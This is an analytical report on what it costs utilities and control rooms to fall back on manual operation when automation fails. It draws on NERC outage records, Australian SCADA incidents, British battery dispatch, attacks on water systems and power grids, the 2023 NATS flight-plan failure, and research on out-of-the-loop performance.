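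Suppose that area loses AGC and spends an hour 50 megawatts short at 59.97 hertz. It violates BAAL after 30 minutes, but if it normally scores 150% on CPS1, that hour lowers its yearly score by only 0.1 percentage points. Even five days like that would leave it at about 138%, well above the minimum. A yearly CPS1 score therefore barely reflects performance under manual control. The utility should calculate CPS1 for the manual hours alone and compare it with the score for matched hours under AGC.

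Even CPS1 can miss poor control in a small area, because a small area barely influences the frequency of a large grid. If the area's errors swing at random between too much and too little, the products in the formula roughly cancel out, and CPS1 hardly changes while neighbouring areas absorb the swings. The typical size of the ACE, in megawatts, would show the problem. Texas has only one balancing area and almost no exchange with its neighbours, so its CPS1 effectively measures the frequency error.

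The 30-minute allowance in BAAL probably suits manual work quite well. A dispatcher who can phone the power stations every few minutes can make several corrections in that time, as long as the readings needed to calculate ACE are still arriving. Losing AGC alone should therefore do much less damage than losing AGC and SCADA together.

### NERC's record of EMS outages

Few grid operators publish figures on lost control systems. When AEMO looked abroad for comparable incidents, it found little, because most operators keep the details confidential. NERC is an exception. Its voluntary reporting scheme collects failures that significantly affected a control centre's ability to make operating decisions for at least 30 minutes. Companies reported 521 between October 2013 and April 2019, about 93 a year. For 2018 to 2020, NERC gives more detail:

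| Year | Outages reported | Median duration | Loss of SCADA | Loss of state estimator or contingency analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 88 | 60 minutes | 23 | 48 |
| 2019 | 74 | 60 minutes | 24 | 36 |
| 2020 | 58 | 62.5 minutes | 30 | 19 |

NERC has since published newer figures. It updates its reference document on EMS failures every two years, and the 2024 revision, in NERC's *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024), analyses events from 2019 to 2023. The 2025 *State of Reliability* review adds data for 2024. NERC counted 33 outages in 2023 and 42 in 2024. Of the 2024 outages, 27 were complete losses of monitoring or control. The average outage between 2020 and 2024 lasted 77 minutes.

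A new reporting rule, rather than better performance, probably explains much of the fall from 88 to 58. From April 2019, the mandatory standard in the United States and several Canadian provinces clearly covered only complete losses of monitoring or control, and many companies seem to have stopped reporting partial ones to the voluntary scheme too. Losses of SCADA, however, rose. Reports from the reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid over wide areas, provide a rough check, because the rule did not apply in some provinces. Reports from US coordinators fell from eight in 2018 to two in 2020, while those from Canadian coordinators rose from four to nine.

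Better repair work can also make the record look worse. NERC credits round-the-clock support teams at many companies with fixing state-estimator problems before they become reportable. Among transmission companies, reported failures of this kind dropped from 40 to 10 between 2018 and 2020, but their median duration rose from 46 to 73 minutes. One likely reason is that problems the teams could fix quickly no longer appeared in the record.

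None of the 220 outages from 2018 to 2020 led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load, and neither did any in 2024. The risk of an outage cutting off customers could still be about one in 70, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing 220 outages in a row without it happening. For the 77 losses of SCADA alone, the same calculation gives about one in 26. Only two of the outages were losses of AGC, both due to software bugs in routine updates, and that is far too few to draw conclusions about balancing by hand.

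More importantly, these durations measure how long restoration took, not how well operators ran the grid in the meantime. Nearly half of the outages disabled only the state estimator or contingency analysis, and operators who lose those for an hour on a calm day may not need to do anything differently. To measure manual performance, NERC would need the area control error and frequency during each outage, the corrections operators made, and data from similar hours without an outage.

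### What the 30-minute threshold hides

A record that leaves out every outage under 30 minutes overstates how long a typical outage lasts. The size of the error depends on how durations vary. The simplest assumption is that they are exponential, which means that an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. The share of outages lasting longer than $t$ minutes is then

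$$P(T > t) = 2^{-t/m}$$

where $m$ is the true median. An outage that has reached 30 minutes will last another $m$ minutes half the time, so

$$\text{reported median} = 30 + m$$

A reported median of 60 minutes therefore implies a true median of 30 minutes. Half of all outages would also be too short to report, so the 58 reported in 2020 would imply a total of about 116.

NERC's averages fit this assumption well. An exponential distribution with a reported median of 62.5 minutes should have a reported mean of about 77 minutes, which matches the average for 2020 to 2024. The median and the average cover different periods, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that EMS outages do not have the very long tail that hurricane repairs have.

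The data don't cover outages shorter than 30 minutes. If a backup system takes over within seconds in most failures, the true median outage could be under a minute and the number of failures many times higher. A utility can check this by logging every interruption, however brief.

The record gives only a rough idea of how often a utility should expect an outage. NERC calculates that EMSs were available 99.992% of the time from 2020 to 2024, which is 42 minutes of outage a year. At 77 minutes per outage, each system would have a reported outage about every 22 months. But in 2020 there were 42 reported outages among 341 registered transmission owners and operators, or about one per company every eight years. Many of those companies may have no control system of their own, which would explain some of the gap. A company's own log would be a better source than either figure for the frequency $f$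 in the yearly cost formula.

### Australia's 18 SCADA failures

AEMO reviewed 18 SCADA incidents that occurred between January 2021 and November 2023, several of which led it to suspend the electricity market. The review helps explain why restoration takes time. AEMO scored each possible contributing factor from 0 (no contribution) to 3 (significant). Failure of a backup system averaged 2.67, compared with 1.44 for procedures and 1.06 for training.

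Backups failed in 16 of the 18 incidents, but this sample can't show how often backups fail overall. It consists largely of cases where the backup had already failed, because a working backup usually prevents the data loss that would lead to a review. AEMO wants its new SCADA working group to study incidents in which backups prevented an outage as well, which would show how often they work. Backup problems also occur outside Australia. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announces a new lesson for North American companies on a SCADA failover event, in which a system switches to its backup.

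Several of the delays had little to do with the difficulty of the repair and should be inexpensive to shorten. In five incidents no alarm sounded, so control-room staff had to spot the fault themselves. In two incidents, a lack of after-hours support significantly delayed the repair. In seven, a control room did not know about planned work on the SCADA system, and AEMO thinks service could have returned sooner if it had known.

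Since April 2023, AEMO's standard has allowed the readings used to dispatch generators to be lost for no more than 30 minutes at a time, down from two hours, and for no more than two hours in any 12 months. In the review's table, one of the nine incidents under the old version breached the standard, compared with six of the nine under the new version. The stricter limit may not explain the whole increase, because the incidents differed, but breach counts are clearly a poor way to compare performance before and after the rule change.

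*SCADA minutes lost*, the measure that AEMO wants companies to monitor, avoids this problem. It is the system's downtime in minutes, which a company can total by month or year to look for trends. Unlike NERC's record, it would include short outages if companies log them all. For example, it would include a 20-minute loss of SCADA at the New South Wales transmission company in October 2022, which NERC's threshold would exclude.

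Counting minutes lost would still miss data that arrives but is wrong. The Queensland script error that stopped automatic frequency control affected only 81 of about 12,000 data points. A measure that counts only total losses would omit this fault, and one that weights each minute by the share of points affected would count an hour of it as 24 seconds. Separately recording how long an AI controller operated incorrectly before anyone acted would help fill this gap.

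The review also gives a rare estimate of how long a power system could keep operating after a major failure. AEMO considers that reliable telephone links would allow it to continue for several hours, with difficulty and risk increasing over time. It adds that control-room staff may lose SCADA only a few times in their careers. Operating records will therefore contain few examples of any one team working without it, and fewer that lasted long enough for staff to tire.

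### Manual and automated dispatch of British batteries

Most recorded outages are too short to show the cost of manual work. Great Britain's electricity control room offers a longer comparison from the reverse change, when it moved a task from people to software. In the Balancing Mechanism, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) pays power stations and batteries to change their output at short notice. Staff used to instruct batteries one by one, which favoured large power stations because one instruction to a gas plant could change output as much as several instructions to batteries. In December 2023, the operator launched the Open Balancing Platform, whose bulk dispatch function sends many instructions at once.

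The usual measure of success is the skip rate. A unit is "skipped" when the operator accepts a more expensive one instead. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) reports an industry complaint that large batteries had an average skip rate of 80% between November 2022 and May 2023.

According to Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain’s battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy*, the operator closed bulk dispatch within weeks of its launch because of technical problems and relaunched it in January 2024. After the relaunch, batteries delivered 47% more energy, and about half of their volume went through the new platform. *Skip rates* (2024), an analysis by the energy research firm Modo Energy, calculates that the battery skip rate fell from 90% in December 2023 to 76% in August 2024.

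Staff continued to dispatch some actions manually, mainly to deal with network limits, and these actions serve as a rough control group. Their skip rate fell by 6 percentage points, from 97% to 91%, while the overall rate fell by 14 points. But the share of batteries not skipped grew by a factor of 3 in the manual group, from 3% to 9%, and by a factor of 2.4 overall, from 10% to 24%, so automation shows no advantage by that measure. The groups also differ in location and purpose, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much of the gain came from the software.

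Many other things changed at the same time. Modo Energy (2025) points to the "30-minute rule" of March 2024, which let the control room use batteries for longer at a time, and to rapid growth in the number of batteries available. Energy-Storage.news' *UK ROUNDUP* describes further changes planned for late 2024, including an updated dispatch algorithm. NESO's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* credits a combination of improvements, including better data and changes to control-room processes.

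The measure also changed. Modo Energy had tried several methods before NESO introduced an official one in December 2024, so the older percentages are not comparable with later ones. NESO's *Skip rates* defines one rate that considers all balancing actions and a narrower "post system action" rate meant to isolate avoidable skips more precisely. NESO has since reissued its data twice to correct errors, according to the notes in *Skip rate in merit all balancing mechanism August 2026* (2026), so anyone making a comparison should download the whole series again.

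Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026) reports that the official skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December, averaging 39% for the year. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the rate for batteries fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. The gains may not have lasted, since the post system action rate was 31% in April 2026 (NESO, 2026) and 39% in July (NESO's later metrics, 2026). Modo Energy found that batteries offered more than twice as much volume in summer 2026 as a year earlier, while NESO accepted almost the same amount. The control room could therefore be working as well as before and still use a smaller share of what batteries offer.

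The cost of the skips is harder to establish. NESO's *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026), a letter to the industry, acknowledges consumer costs as an important concern. NESO's total balancing costs do not measure the cost of skips, because they include every action the operator pays for. They were almost the same in April (£304 million) and July (£302 million), although the skip rates in those months were quite different. A proper estimate would multiply the volume of each avoidable skip by the difference in price. For example, if the operator bought 50 megawatt-hours at £120 per megawatt-hour when a suitable battery was offering the same volume at £90, the skip cost £1,500.

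That £1,500 counts as inefficiency in the event-cost formula, since customers lose no power. The British figures show how a utility could measure this part of the cost, but it can't just reverse them to predict the cost of going back to manual dispatch, because the control room now has far more batteries to instruct than it did in 2023 and its staff have had less practice instructing them one by one. A return to manual dispatch today could well be less efficient than the old manual system was.

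## Incident reports: grids, water systems and air traffic control working by hand

The British battery figures measure the cost of slower work on ordinary days, when no customer lost power. Investigations of failures are a better source for the other parts of the event cost. Investigators also often give times to the minute, so very different failures can be placed on the same timeline, from the loss of automation ($t_0$) to its return ($t_5$). The failures below were all forced, and none involved an AI controller.

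### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers locked out the operators at a Ukrainian electricity distribution company and opened circuit breakers while the operators watched the cursor move on the screen. The attackers also hit two other distribution companies that afternoon, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The operators noticed immediately, so $t_0$ and $t_1$ were practically the same moment.

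Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in March 2016 that power returned in one to six hours, depending on the area. The outage therefore totaled between 225,000 and 1.35 million customer-hours. If the average customer waited three hours and would have used 0.6 kilowatts, the loss was about 400 megawatt-hours. At an assumed value of $5 per kilowatt-hour, that would be about $2 million. There seems to be no public figure for the actual cost or the extra crew hours.

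Restoring the automation took at least 240 times as long as the slowest reversion to manual control. The attackers had overwritten the built-in software of communication devices at 16 substations, so the devices could not receive commands from the control centre. Zetter reported that more than two months after the attack, the control centres were still not fully working and staff were still operating the breakers at those substations by hand.

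Manual switching worked partly because the equipment allowed it. Zetter noted that many American control systems have no manual backup, so recovery from a similar attack there could take longer. The short outage is also little evidence of how well the companies could have coped with a second problem. During those two months, they would have had to send a crew to any new fault at one of the 16 substations before anyone could reroute power around it.

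### Australia's grid operator loses its readings, January 2021

At 13:44 on 24 January 2021, an operator in AEMO's New South Wales control room silenced a repeating alarm, and again about 25 seconds later, which was normal practice. A software bug corrupted the record of those clicks as the system copied it to the standby servers. According to AEMO (2021), the copying that keeps the two control centres identical then spread the fault to both. At 15:46, AEMO lost SCADA for all its eastern and southern regions. It couldn't switch to its Queensland site because that site had failed in the same way.

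There had been signs of trouble for two hours. The system logged delays in its data at 13:47 and 13:49, but nobody had set an alarm for them. The first alarm, for an intermittent fault in the link between the sites, reached the control room at 14:08. At 15:17 staff called in technical support, and Snowy Hydro, a large hydroelectric company, told AEMO that its AGC signals, which should arrive every four seconds, had been late since about 13:56.

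Those two hours are the part of the incident most like an AI controller going wrong. The automation was still sending instructions, and the people receiving them had evidence of a problem that the people in charge lacked. AEMO had known about a potential bug since 20 January. The supplier recommended a patch the next day, and AEMO planned to install it in March because nobody yet knew what triggered the bug or that it could bring down the main servers.

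After the failure, AEMO asked every generator on AGC to switch it off and follow its five-minute targets by hand. It asked the transmission companies, whose own SCADA still worked, to watch voltages and line flows. AEMO's data has 58 generating units on AGC at 16:05, 37 at 16:10 and two at 16:20, which suggests that the switch to manual control took about half an hour. This estimate is uncertain because the failure damaged the data, which is the only record of the timing. The data has no units on AGC at 15:50 and 58 at 15:55, and AEMO believes that some of it is wrong.

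No customers lost power. Frequency stayed between 49.9 and about 50.16 hertz (the Australian standard is 50), and spent only about four seconds above 50.15. Automation that was still working did much to keep it stable. Generators with the right governor settings reduced their output when frequency rose, and at one point their combined output was 1,157 megawatts below their targets. If all generators had followed their targets exactly, the grid would have had a substantial surplus. AEMO had begun introducing those settings at large generators only four months earlier, so the same manual procedure might have gone worse in 2019.

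Luck also helped. A bushfire in South Australia tripped two high-voltage lines and a smaller one at 16:43, two minutes before AEMO's readings were fully back to normal. AEMO's *Preliminary Report* says the local transmission company was monitoring the grid at the time and regularly checking what another failure would do. If the fire had tripped the lines an hour earlier, AEMO would have had to manage the consequences by telephone.

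AEMO restored its readings between 16:41 and 16:45, had asked all generators to go back on AGC by 16:53, and had a working backup again by 16:56. It didn't identify the cause until 19:55, three hours after it had started relying on the system again. Restoration took about 70 minutes if a working backup is enough to count the automation as checked, and more than four hours if the check requires knowing the cause.

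### Two Victorian failures

Three weeks later, AusNet, which runs the transmission network in the state of Victoria, lost its own SCADA. The first server failed at 04:59 on 16 February 2021, with no effect because others took over. By 07:00, all of them had failed. They used the same type of solid-state drive, and a firmware flaw stopped the drives once they passed a certain running time.

AusNet sent staff to its most important substations to watch for alarms and phone them in, like the American "human remote terminal units". Operators could still use a limited number of displays and do some switching through a secondary system. AEMO asked large generators in the state to come off automatic generation control (AGC) and follow local targets, and it saw no gross errors in dispatch. SCADA returned at 08:07, after 64 minutes. A backup server was ready at about 13:00, and full redundancy returned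 at around noon the next day. The recovery time could therefore be about one, six or 29 hours, depending on which of these events counts as recovery.

On 22 April 2023, AusNet lost SCADA again, this time for much longer. Network equipment failed at both its main and backup data centres at about 15:46, and normal readings didn't return to AEMO's control room until about 05:37 the next morning, nearly 14 hours later. AEMO's *Victoria market suspension on 22 April 2023* (2024) traces the outage to a firmware fault in a network switch, which also prevented the secondary switch from taking over. AusNet finished updating the firmware at both sites in late June.

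The same company in the same state therefore had one outage 13 times as long as another. A planner who knew only about the 2021 incident would have arranged for about an hour of manual work. AusNet has since set up a single round-the-clock support team, which aims to resolve problems within four hours. The company also aims for 99.95% availability, which allows about 4.4 hours of outage a year, so the 2023 failure alone exceeded three years' allowance.

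The returning data also caused problems. Between 18:48 and 19:34, AEMO's calculation of Victorian demand jumped up and down by about 200 megawatts several times, mainly because readings from two hydroelectric stations kept switching between good and suspect. Although the jumps did not affect dispatch, AEMO removed the affected periods from the data it uses to train its forecasting models, so that outage readings would not be treated as normal demand. Any utility that uses machine learning in its control room will have similar work to do after operating manually, and the cost of return should include it.

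### What a suspended market costs

Normally, generators offer electricity at various prices, and AEMO's dispatch software chooses the cheapest workable combination every five minutes and calculates a price for each region. If AEMO can no longer run that process properly, it can suspend the market. Generators still have to produce what the grid needs, but AEMO pays them scheduled prices, which it calculates in advance from recent averages. This avoids prices based on bad readings, but the scheduled prices don't reflect current conditions on the grid.

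Under the rules in January 2021, AEMO could suspend the market over a SCADA failure only if it had missed at least six consecutive five-minute dispatch instructions, did not expect its systems back within ten minutes, and had dispatch errors above a set size, such as 200 megawatts in New South Wales. During the failure, some errors exceeded the limit because governors were correctly moving generators away from their targets. But the market stayed open because the dispatch software kept running on old values and no instructions were missed.

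Two limits on Queensland power lines normally update with live readings of what each line can carry. During the outage, the software used the last good values, and the limits forced several generators to reduce output. The Queensland electricity price reached A$15,000 per megawatt-hour for five minutes, then fell to about minus A$1,000 for 15 minutes as generators changed their offers. It averaged A$2,387 over the half hour.

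If Queensland was using 7,000 megawatts, a round number for illustration, that half hour of electricity had a market value of about A$8.4 million. At A$300 per megawatt-hour, roughly the average elsewhere during the outage, it would have been worth A$1.05 million. Most of the difference would be a transfer from buyers to sellers, and many of them would have offset it with contracts. The difference is a cost of returning to manual control only to the extent that more expensive generators burned fuel while cheaper ones were held back.

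Victoria's market was suspended from 16:20 on 22 April 2023 until 17:00 the next day, more than 11 hours after the readings had returned. AEMO's notices, reproduced in WattClarity's *Glitch with Victorian SCADA data triggers (>24 hour) Market Suspension* (2023), show that AEMO went back to prices from its dispatch software from 04:35 on the second day, although the suspension formally continued. The length of a suspension is therefore a poor guide to how long people worked without automation.

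AEMO paid generators A$10.37 million for energy at schedule prices and A$120,415 for services that steady the frequency. Schedule prices can be lower than the cost of running a gas-fired plant, so the rules provide for compensation, calculated from a benchmark cost for each type of plant. Of the 31 companies eligible, 11 shared A$266,918 in compensation, about 2.5% of what all 31 had earned under the schedule. Pelican Point Power earned A$83,439 and received another A$64,152 in compensation, while the operators of some of the largest coal plants received none. Electricity retailers and large users in four states paid the bill.

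The A$266,918 compensation figure in the official report measures how far the schedule fell short of certain generators' costs, not the cost of the reversion. The shortfall can be large even if dispatch was perfectly efficient. A gas plant that ran during the suspension might have burned the same gas on a normal evening and recovered the cost through the market price. The figure also excludes AusNet's repairs, the staff on overnight duty and any fuel wasted because AEMO was working with poor data. To measure that waste, AEMO would have to rerun the dispatch software with corrected readings and compare the fuel cost of the result with that of the generators' actual output.

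More recent market suspensions provide little further information about cost. On 17 March 2023, a SCADA failure led to a 55-minute suspension of the New South Wales market, according to notices on WattClarity. The market was suspended again on 23 March 2026, when a SCADA-related problem interrupted normal dispatch and pricing. AEMO has published a preliminary report on the 2026 suspension, according to WattClarity's *Energy ministers greenlight ESEM consultation package, with maiden tender targeted for 2027*.

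An event in September 2024 differed from these because AEMO lost its dispatch software. Dispatch instructions stopped at 13:25 on 5 September, and AEMO's *NEM Market Suspension on 5 September 2024* (2024) records that it asked generators to follow targets from an earlier dispatch forecast. AEMO suspended the market in every region from 13:55 to 15:10, with no effect on customers' supply, according to its *Statement on market suspension*. The earlier forecast was good enough for an hour or so on a spring afternoon. This event is closer to losing an AI optimiser than a SCADA failure is, because people still had their readings and lost only the system that issued instructions.

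### Minnesota's water systems, July 2026

The attacks of 26 and 27 July 2026 struck more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota within about a day. Only a few cities have described what happened to them, although similar attacks on many utilities in the same state and season should make an unusually good natural experiment.

Of the Minnesota cities affected, Braham suffered most. The attackers had switched off its well, and the treatment plant stopped too. The operator noticed on Monday morning because the water tower needed refilling and no water was coming. "There was power", Mayor Nate George said in MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems*, but nothing was directing the water. The low tower was a physical sign that hackers could not falsify remotely, but it appeared only after the stored water had started to run down.

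The city announced the outage at about 9:30 and lifted its request to save water later that day. No taps are known to have run dry. The lost service was therefore the water people chose not to use for part of a day, which was probably worth very little to them. MPR News doesn't give the tower's water level or the rate of use, so it is impossible to tell whether Braham had hours to spare or only minutes.

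Plymouth's loss was less serious than Braham's. It affected only equipment connected by mobile phone networks, at two water towers and several lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. Public works director Michael Thompson said that the city had planned for such events and that staff "just had to physically go out" to check that the sites were working. The pumps apparently kept running under local control, so staff only had to replace the lost readings. This explains why Plymouth, which has far more people than Braham, reported no change in water levels or quality.

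Thompson mentioned extra staff but not how many, so this rough estimate uses assumed figures. If there were eight lift stations, staff would have ten sites to visit. Visiting each site three times a day, at half an hour per visit including the drive, would take 15 hours a day, or about two extra people. At $60 an hour, that would cost $900 a day. Hourly visits would take 120 hours a day and cost $7,200. The frequency of visits is therefore likely to affect the cost more than the number of sites, and it depends on how quickly a tower can drain or a lift station can overflow.

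Braham's labour cost is harder to estimate. If both members of its two-person department spent four hours a day running the plant for the eight days to 4 August, they would have worked 64 hours, costing $3,840 at the same rate. If someone had to be there day and night, the total would be 192 hours and $11,520, though two people could not have kept that up for long. It is unclear from the public accounts which estimate is closer.

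South St. Paul and Maple Plain both reported that the attack had affected some automated controls and that staff had maintained normal water and wastewater operations. The announcements quoted by MPR News share much of their wording, including the phrase "established contingency procedures were immediately implemented", so they may be based on a shared template. Both statements could still be true, but they are weak evidence that the procedures worked well because neither includes a time, a number of staff or a description of what people did.

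None of these cities' statements includes the cost of overtime or replacement equipment. Those figures may eventually appear in council budgets, probably combined with spending on the investigation and better security.

In Minot, North Dakota, staff reportedly ran the water system by hand for 16 hours in March 2026. A utility with two full shifts of qualified people could manage that. In a department the size of Braham's, each person would have to work eight hours alone and then be ready for another shift.

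### British air traffic control, August 2023

The cases so far reveal little about manual capacity, because people either restored the service in full or never quite lost it. The failure of Britain's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 is much more informative, because the work was processing flight plans, which are easy to count, and there were far too many for people to handle.

NATS, which controls most air traffic over the United Kingdom, needs a plan for each flight before its controllers can manage it. Software receives the plans from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, and converts them for the controllers' systems. At 08:32 that morning, it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points on the route, Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, shared the code DVL. The software mistook one for the other, could not identify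 where the flight would leave British airspace, and shut down to avoid passing on bad data. The backup system then processed the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

Controllers still had radar and radios, so aircraft already in the air were safe. NATS also had a buffer of about four hours of flight data stored in the controllers' system. Staff began entering new flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, whereas the software could process several hundred. Manual capacity was therefore 15% of the normal load if that load was 400 plans an hour, or 7.5% if it was 800.

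Even a small manual capacity makes the buffer last longer, because people replace some of what is used up. With a buffer of $B$ hours and a manual capacity of $m$, and assuming steady demand, the time until the buffer runs out is

$$\frac{B}{1-m}$$

With $B$ at 4 hours and $m$ at 15%, this is 4.7 hours, so manual work gained NATS only about 40 minutes. The software was working again at around 14:30, six hours after it failed. To keep going until then, people would have had to enter a third of the normal load, about 133 plans an hour.

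NATS couldn't know that morning how long the repair would take. It began restricting traffic before the stored data ran out and lifted the last restrictions shortly after 18:00. The restrictions kept flights safe by reducing demand, much as a water utility does when it asks residents to save water, but a passenger loses much more from a cancelled flight than a resident does from postponing a car wash. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day, and many aircraft and crews ended up in the wrong places, so disruption continued after the software had recovered.

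An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, found in its final report of November 2024 that the failure had affected more than 700,000 passengers. It estimated the cost at £75 million to £100 million, or roughly £110 to £140 per passenger. Airlines and passengers bore most of this cost, so NATS had less financial reason to invest in a faster recovery than the total suggests. Braham's insurance similarly reduced what the city itself stood to lose from an earlier attack.

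Much of the delay was organisational. The on-call engineer was at home for the bank holiday and needed about an hour and a half to reach the site after attempts to fix the system remotely failed. NATS did not ask the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. In the simple model above, the buffer ran out about 1.3 hours before the repair was complete. A qualified engineer on site might have saved that much time, for much less money than hiring enough people to double the manual rate.

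NATS's backup failed because it ran the same software on the same data. AEMO's backup copied the same corrupted record in 2021, and AusNet's servers all contained the same type of drive. An AI controller backed up by a second copy of its model would have the same weakness. The copy would protect against a broken computer, but it would respond to an unusual input exactly as the first would. People, or a simpler controller designed separately, are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

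### Comparing the cases

| Case | Reversion time | Service lost | Until automation was back | Extra staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 1 to 6 hours | Power to about 225,000 customers | More than 2 months | No figure | No figure |
| AEMO, January 2021 | Uncertain, perhaps half an hour | None | About 70 minutes | No figure | Price spikes, no total |
| Victoria, February 2021 | No figure | None reported | 64 minutes | Crews at main substations, no number | No figure |
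| Victoria, April 2023 | No figure | None reported | Nearly 14 hours | No figure | A$266,918 in compensation |
| Braham, 2026 | 1.5 to 2 hours | Residents used less water for part of a day | More than 8 days | Department of two, hours unknown | No figure |
| Plymouth, 2026 | No figure | None | More than a day | Some, no number | No figure |
| British flight plans, 2023 | Never reached normal service by hand | More than 1,500 flights | About 6 hours | No figure | £75 million to £100 million |

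None of the entries in the column for extra staff gives the number of hours worked. Labour was the largest item in the worked example of a town water plant, and it is probably the easiest for a utility to record, because staff fill in timesheets anyway. Investigators usually want to know why the automation failed and how to prevent a repeat, and the hours staff spent at substations hardly matter for that.

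Longer restorations also don't always mean larger losses of service. Braham was without normal automation for more than a week and its residents lost very little service, while NATS restored its software in six hours and the cost was enormous. The difference is mostly in how much work staff could do by hand. Two people could run Braham's whole plant, but NATS's staff could do only a small fraction of the software's work. A utility can find out which case it resembles by measuring, on an ordinary day, how much of its normal workload its staff can do by hand in an hour.

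The cases are a poor basis for estimating how often manual operation succeeds. Suppose 100 utilities lose their automation, and 95 of them carry on by hand without customers noticing. If reporters hear about all five failures but only ten of the successes, a third of the published cases will be failures, although the true rate is 5%. Utilities' own announcements probably bias the estimate the other way, because cities have good reasons to describe their responses as smooth. Most of the affected cities in Minnesota have said nothing publicly, so it isn't clear which bias is stronger there. The state could help by asking every affected utility to report the same six times, whether or not its customers noticed anything.

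The causes of delay are just as hard to separate. In Ukraine, the attackers cut the power and disabled the remote controls in the same afternoon. The one to six hours it took to restore power therefore include finding out which breakers were open and reaching them in winter, as well as learning to work without SCADA. A utility that switched off its automation as planned would not also have an outage to repair.

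The published costs also measure different things. The British total is the cost of having too little manual capacity, since almost none of it was spent on the people typing in flight plans. The Australian compensation mainly reflects how the market's rules divide up fuel costs. The losses from the 2021 attack on the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, came largely from its decision to halt the pipeline instead of operating it by hand. Adding or averaging these figures would be meaningless. They are more useful as values for separate terms of the event-cost formula. The NATS figure can be used for lost service and the Victorian figure for part of the payments between companies, but labour has yet to be measured.

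## Simulator experiments: people taking over from automation

Incident reports can't separate time lost to lack of practice from time lost driving to a site or looking for a fault. Simulator experiments can, because they give everyone the same plant and the same failure and vary only how much the automation was doing beforehand. Most of this research comes from cockpits, nuclear control rooms and laboratory tasks. It mainly covers how quickly people notice a problem ($t_0$ to $t_1$ on the reversion timeline) and how well they perform once they are in control ($t_3$ to $t_4$).

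### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been supervising automation often struggle to take over when it stops, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic explanation. Experienced process operators can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, whereas novices overshoot and swing around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may control the plant like a novice, and can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction. People also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which makes the job harder than normal.

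Operators taking over from automation need to know what the process is doing, as well as have the skill to control it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such preparation and has to act on very little information.

Operators may also notice a failure late. Even motivated people can't monitor a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller can hold the pressure steady despite a growing leak by opening a valve further. The pressure drops only after the valve is fully open, so the operator learns of the leak when the controller can no longer compensate for it.

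Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast the process moves. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, only automation can respond. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut the process down. In between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. This is the same as comparing reversion time with buffer time. Most water systems are at the slow end of the range.

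*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of it with a navigation task in which an expert system (software that follows rules taken from human experts) helped people make decisions. The experimenters varied how much of the task the system did, then made it fail and timed the decisions people made on their own. People were slower after the failure if they had poor *situation awareness* (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next). Those who had kept some control of the decisions did better than those who had given it all up. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people stop actively processing information when a machine decides for them.

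Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a later experiment in which 30 people did a more demanding simulated control task and the automation failed several times. Endsley and Kaber divided the work into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Automating the last step helped most while the automation worked, but people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered less well when it failed. The effect of automation therefore depends on which part of the job it takes over, as well as on how much.

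### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

If a higher degree of automation (DOA) makes the takeover worse, a utility should expect a fully autonomous plant to have a longer reversion time than one where software only gives advice. Christopher Wickens and colleagues call this idea the *lumberjack effect*, as in "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote.

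The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment, from least to most automated and from worst to best performance. They treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

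$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four degrees of automation can be compared in six pairs. If performance were worse with more automation in five pairs and better in one, tau would be (1 − 5) ÷ 6, or −0.67.

More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (average tau of 0.51 over 16 experiments). When it broke down completely and people had to do the task themselves, more automation was associated with worse performance (average tau of −0.34 over nine experiments). Both results were statistically significant. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

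The drop was much steeper, with a tau of −0.90, when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. This boundary would matter to utilities because it separates an AI that forecasts demand from one that sets the chemical dose. Only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. The boundary makes sense psychologically, but two experiments are weak evidence for a tau of −0.90.

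Tau also measures how consistent an effect is, not how big it is. A takeover that is always two seconds slower gives the same tau as one that is always two hours slower, so the meta-analysis gives no number of minutes to add to a reversion time. Most participants were students. Only three of the 18 experiments included professionals, too few to show whether expertise protects people.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

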